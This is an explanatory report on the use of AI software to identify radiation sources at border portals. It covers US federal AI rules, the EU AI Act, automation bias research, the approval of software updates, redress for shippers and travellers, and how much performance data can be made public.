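Callahan was defending her former office, and her examples come from work with cities, where one organisation has to bring many others together. She did not mention portals, which customs already operated, so her argument applies mainly to Securing the Cities. The explanatory statement gives some grounds for concern about that programme. In it, Congress criticised FEMA for withholding preparedness grants until the last week of fiscal year 2025 and for still delaying access to them nearly four months later. In the same statement, Congress gave FEMA the money for city detectors six weeks before the World Cup began.

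### US rules on government AI

An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Homeland Security's 2025 inventory lists 238 uses but omits classified and sensitive ones, so a missing entry for isotope identification would be weak evidence that the department does not use AI for it. Customs might also not count such software as AI. Handheld identifiers are sold as finished products, and buyers may not know whether the manufacturer used a library of patterns or a neural network.

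Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025), defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

Software that determines whether a portal alarm sounds seems to meet this definition. Nobody checks a load that it passes, and a missed source could injure people. This is less clear for a handheld identifier, because the officer also considers the shipping papers, the goods and where along the trailer the radiation is strongest. Customs could argue that the isotope on the screen is only one input, although an officer who sees "potassium-40" on the screen and fertiliser on the papers is likely to release the truck mainly because of the screen.

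The memorandum sets out seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. Because the memorandum is general, the right-hand column below suggests what each practice could mean for radiation screening.

| Required practice | Possible meaning at a border |
|---|---|
| Test before use, under conditions like the real ones | Use sources and cargo that the developers have not practised on |
| Assess the impact in writing | Record the expected savings, the likely errors and who reviewed them |
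| Monitor performance during use | Watch for changes as trade, sensors and software change |
| Train the people who use it | Teach officers what a confidence figure means and when to call a specialist |
| Provide human oversight and a fail-safe | Decide who can overrule the software and what happens if it stops |
| Offer remedies or appeals | Let a traveller or shipper ask for a human review |
| Consult users and the public | Ask officers, port operators and patients about alarms |

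The testing requirement still applies when the agency cannot see the manufacturer's code or training data. In that case the agency has to test the product by giving it inputs and observing the outputs. This suits commercial identifiers, whose methods are usually secret.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. An agency that did not comply had to stop the high-impact use, unless its chief AI officer had waived a practice because following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact, so it can avoid the practices without a waiver by deciding that its use of the software is not.

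The memorandum exempts national security systems. In US law these are mostly intelligence, military command and weapons systems, along with systems that must be kept classified, so the exemption does not obviously cover a portal that screens trucks for radiation. However, some of the data such a portal uses may be classified, and customs has published nothing on how it treats the portal software.

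The explanatory statement required Homeland Security to brief the congressional appropriations committees by 29 July 2026 on its AI activities, including new uses. Members could have asked about radiation software at that briefing.

### The EU AI Act at a border post

The European Union's AI Act, which Lithuania must apply, puts its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses, including some at borders. The border category covers lie detectors, assessments of the risk a person poses, help with asylum and visa applications, and systems that detect or identify people. Software that identifies isotopes in cargo, such as a trailer of blueberries, does not fit the category because all of these uses concern people.

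It is harder to say whether the EU AI Act's border category covers a detector that travellers walk past. The category includes systems that assess a security or health risk posed by a person entering the EU, and an instrument that displays "nuclear" when someone walks by arguably does that. A border service could reply that the instrument measures radiation and an officer assesses the person. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The question will remain open until a regulator or court rules on it.

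The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A portal that only looked for weapon material might qualify for this exemption. Lithuania's portals also keep contaminated food and unlicensed sources out of the country, so it is hard to argue that they serve national security exclusively. The exemption therefore probably does not remove most European cargo screening from the Act, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include such screening either.

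The Act's definition of AI also matters because it could cover one instrument but not another that reports the same isotope. A plastic portal that compares a count with a fixed level is unlikely to be an AI system, whereas a neural network trained on spectra almost certainly is. The status of programs that fit a spectrum with library patterns is less clear.

Even if a walk-past detector counted as high-risk, the duties for high-risk systems would not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including border control. From then on, users will have to assign trained people to oversee the systems, and will have to keep the logs for at least six months. National laws on radiation protection, customs and data protection apply in the meantime.

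### What the laboratory experts recommended

In September 2025, Jessica Baweja, Prashant Jain and Alan Evans, from three US national laboratories, published *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, a paper advising the Office of International Nuclear Security, the part of the US Energy Department that helps other countries protect nuclear material. The paper summarises the views of 15 laboratory experts, who answered a questionnaire and took part in two discussions that August.

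The experts wanted AI to inform human decision-makers, not act autonomously. They recommended starting with small pilot projects and basic resources such as evaluation methods and teaching materials. Most thought the office should advise partner countries on testing commercial products, without certifying them or developing its own. Only one wanted it to build AI tools. One expert said that to teach testing "we need to do the work", but without producing a list of approved and rejected products.

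Their top priorities were physical security monitoring, cybersecurity and threats from insiders at nuclear sites. Border screening was not a priority. But the problem they described with cameras and perimeter sensors, many alarms and few intruders, resembles the one at borders. An expert who had tested commercial video software against simulated intrusions warned that comparing products' rates of true and false detections requires a careful method. The disputes over the Nevada portal tests were also about how to make such comparisons.

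The measures of success the experts proposed are less helpful for radiation screening. Baweja and colleagues list fewer staff hours, faster detection and response, higher efficiency and cheaper training. Software that cleared every alarm instantly would do well on nearly all of these. The experts also wanted measurable security improvements. For identification software, the most important would be the share of known sources that the software and the officer together correctly stop.

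The 15 respondents were technical specialists from laboratories that do this kind of work for the government, and some answered as groups. They agreed that a person should decide, but this was their professional judgment, and they did not test whether people supervise such software well.

### Whether software may clear an alarm alone

The principle that AI should only advise is difficult to apply strictly at a portal. An ordinary plastic portal already automatically determines which trucks to stop, and nobody proposes that officers examine the readings of the millions of trucks that set off no alarm. Machine learning changes how trucks are selected and makes the selection harder to explain.

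Software can have three levels of authority over alarms. It can suggest an isotope to the officer, clear certain alarms while an officer can still step in, or prevent an alarm from sounding. The machine-learning software on some American seaport portals may already prevent alarms from sounding.

The argument for giving software this authority is that it saves labour, 2,250 officer-hours per million vehicles in the earlier invented example. Requiring an officer to confirm each clearance with a full inspection would eliminate that saving. Requiring only a quick look at the screen would preserve most of it but might add little protection. Congress has funded a similar change for X-ray images. The House Appropriations Committee included AI among its 2025 investments to reduce officers' manual review of cargo and vehicle images.

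The argument against letting software clear loads on its own is that holding a harmless truck usually delays it by minutes, while releasing a dangerous one can do irreversible harm. A rule could reflect this difference by letting software raise any alarm on its own but clear only loads that closely match common natural material, with an officer checking the rest. This would keep much of the time saved by automation, because natural goods cause so many of the alarms. It would also depend on the software recognising loads unlike those it was trained on, which many neural networks do poorly.

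Responsibility is easier to assign when an official has approved in writing the rule the software uses to clear vehicles. That official, rather than the port officer, can then fairly answer for a truck that the software never showed the officer. Responsibility for refusing the blueberries at Šalčininkai was clearer because people made the decision.

### Automation bias

Human oversight helps only if people notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, either by following bad advice or by failing to act when the machine gives no warning.

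Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students carry out simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid that alerted them to events. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves.

Automation bias affects professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong.

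| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The table allows a rough estimate of how much a human check might help in radiation screening. If identification software labels 2 per cent of real threats as harmless, and officers catch these errors as often as the radiologists did, inexperienced officers would reduce the errors to 1.6 per cent and very experienced officers to 1.1 per cent.

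Reading breast scans is a different task from assessing radiation alarms, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem. Officers can check a reading against a cargo's papers, which should help them. But the suggestions in the experiment were wrong 30 per cent of the time, and officers have more reason to trust an identifier that is nearly always right.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people a simulated baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Real threats at a border are far rarer than that.

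Distrust of machines is also a problem, as customs officials feared when the spectroscopic portals kept raising false alarms for weapon material. An officer may trust the software when it reports something harmless but doubt it when it reports something dangerous, and both habits lead the officer to release the load.

Training officers to be careful is unlikely to solve this alone, since the radiologists were already trained. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners more practice and shows how often they miss one. A similar exercise for radiation would occasionally give officers a wrong label and record whether they questioned it. The exercise would take some officer time, and supervisors would have to remove the false entry before it delayed a real truck.

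### Approving updates and recording overrides

A portal's panels may stay in place for decades while its software changes many times. Each change can alter which loads the portal stops, so later versions need approval as well as the first. Customs itself chose the revised portal settings of the 2010s, but it has not published a procedure for approving changes to its machine-learning software.

The 2026 reorganisation divides the knowledge needed for such approvals among three bodies. The Science and Technology Directorate has $21.5 million to develop detection capability, the policy office assesses the risks, and customs runs the portals. If a retrained model clears more granite but performs slightly worse on an improbable threat, customs would see most of the benefit, while the policy office should know most about the added risk. The explanatory statement does not name who would decide,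 though the coordinator would be a natural choice.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices plan for frequent changes to AI software by describing in advance which changes they will make and how they will test each one. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs a new review. A border service could similarly approve routine retraining on new cargo in advance and require a full test whenever the list of isotopes or the clearing rule changes. Small approved changes can add up, so the service would also have to compare the current version with the original.

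Testing an update requires records, and the most useful ones show where officers and software disagreed. An officer overrides the software by acting against its result, for example by opening a trailer it labelled harmless. The number of overrides is hard to interpret alone, because it can be low when the software is excellent or when nobody questions it.

In an invented example, software labels 1,000 alarms and gets 20 wrong. Officers override 15 labels, 8 of which were wrong. The log contains the 15 disagreements and, if someone recorded the outcomes, the 8 errors. The other 12 errors are among the 985 labels that officers accepted, which nobody reviews afterwards. If specialists re-examined 100 of those labels at random, they would find about one error on average and would have a 28 per cent chance of finding none.

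Re-examining accepted labels is worthwhile for finding common mistakes, but a service still needs tests with known sources for rare threats. The records should include the spectrum, the software version, the label, the officer's decision and what the load turned out to be. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether an update had caused an error.

Records also affect how officers behave. An officer who expects blame for every override that proves unnecessary will override the software less often. If nobody reviews wrongly accepted labels, accepting the software's answer becomes the safest choice for the officer's career, even when it is not the safest for the public.

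### Redress for travellers and shippers

Most people wrongly delayed by a radiation alarm want the delay to end, and the quickest way to end it is a second measurement or a call to a specialist. Patients may have to explain an illness to a stranger. This loss of privacy can matter more to them than the delay, and a later apology does not undo it.

Homeland Security's complaints programme for travellers, the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, is best suited to people who are repeatedly matched to someone else's record in a database. It is less useful to a patient whom officers stopped once because the software correctly detected iodine-131, since the instrument made no error and the complaint would be about how the officers behaved.

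The explanatory statement contains a request for the department to report by 27 October 2026 on its collection and use of personal information, including how people can seek redress if they think a departmental risk assessment has wrongly led to extra screening. A radiation alarm may not count as a risk assessment in this sense, and the request covers individuals, not companies.

Shippers have fewer options under American law. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims arising from the detention of goods by customs officers. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to claims for goods damaged while officers held them. If software misidentified a load of fruit as nuclear material and the fruit spoiled while specialists examined the data, the owner would probably have to bear the loss or claim on insurance.

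One argument for this rule is that officers who feared lawsuits might release loads they should hold. But under the rule, the agency does not pay for many of the delays its software causes, so it has less reason to buy software that causes fewer. Leaving truck drivers' waiting time out of a cost-benefit analysis has a similar effect. A small fund to compensate for perishable goods lost through wrong identifications would shift some of that cost back to the agency, but it would need a reliable way to establish that an identification was wrong.

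Companies may also struggle to challenge a result they cannot see. In the Indonesian shrimp case, the Food and Drug Administration confirmed the caesium in a laboratory and published the finding, so the company knew what it had to answer. If a border service tells an exporter only that its load was identified as "nuclear", the exporter cannot ask an independent laboratory whether the spectrum supports that result. Giving the exporter the spectrum would be fairer, but the service would have to consider what it reveals about its instruments.

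### How much performance data can be public

Secrecy about how often a portal misses each kind of source keeps smugglers from learning where it is weak, but it also makes poor equipment and overstated claims harder to detect.

A border service can publish some information at little risk because it does not show which loads would get through. This includes the number of nuisance alarms, the average time officers take to resolve them, how often the service calls specialists and how many software updates it has installed. The service can also disclose who tested the software, whether the testers were independent of the developer and whether they used sources the developer had not seen.

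Detection performance is the harder category. Publishing a single average over many sources would reveal less than publishing a detailed breakdown, but averages can mislead, as the National Research Council's committee showed with the detection office's combined score.

Auditors from the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general who have security clearance can read classified tests that the public cannot see, and publish conclusions without the numbers. This worked well during the spectroscopic portal programme, when auditors exposed weaknesses in the tests. It depends on auditors having enough time and technical help, and on the Department of Homeland Security acting on their advice. Congress noted in the explanatory statement that the department still had at least 20 unaddressed recommendations from the Government Accountability Office's work on duplication across government.

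The 2026 law also requires the department to brief the congressional appropriations committees every quarter on its major purchases, including the current performance targets, how they have changed and whether a programme is paused. If the portal replacement programme is large enough to qualify, members will be able to ask whether the new monitors still raise more needless alarms than the old ones.

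When the high-risk duties of the EU AI Act take effect, authorities will have to register border systems covered by the Act in a non-public part of the EU database, which the Commission and national regulators will be able to access. Cargo identification software will probably not be registered there, since the Act's list of high-risk border uses covers only systems that deal with people.
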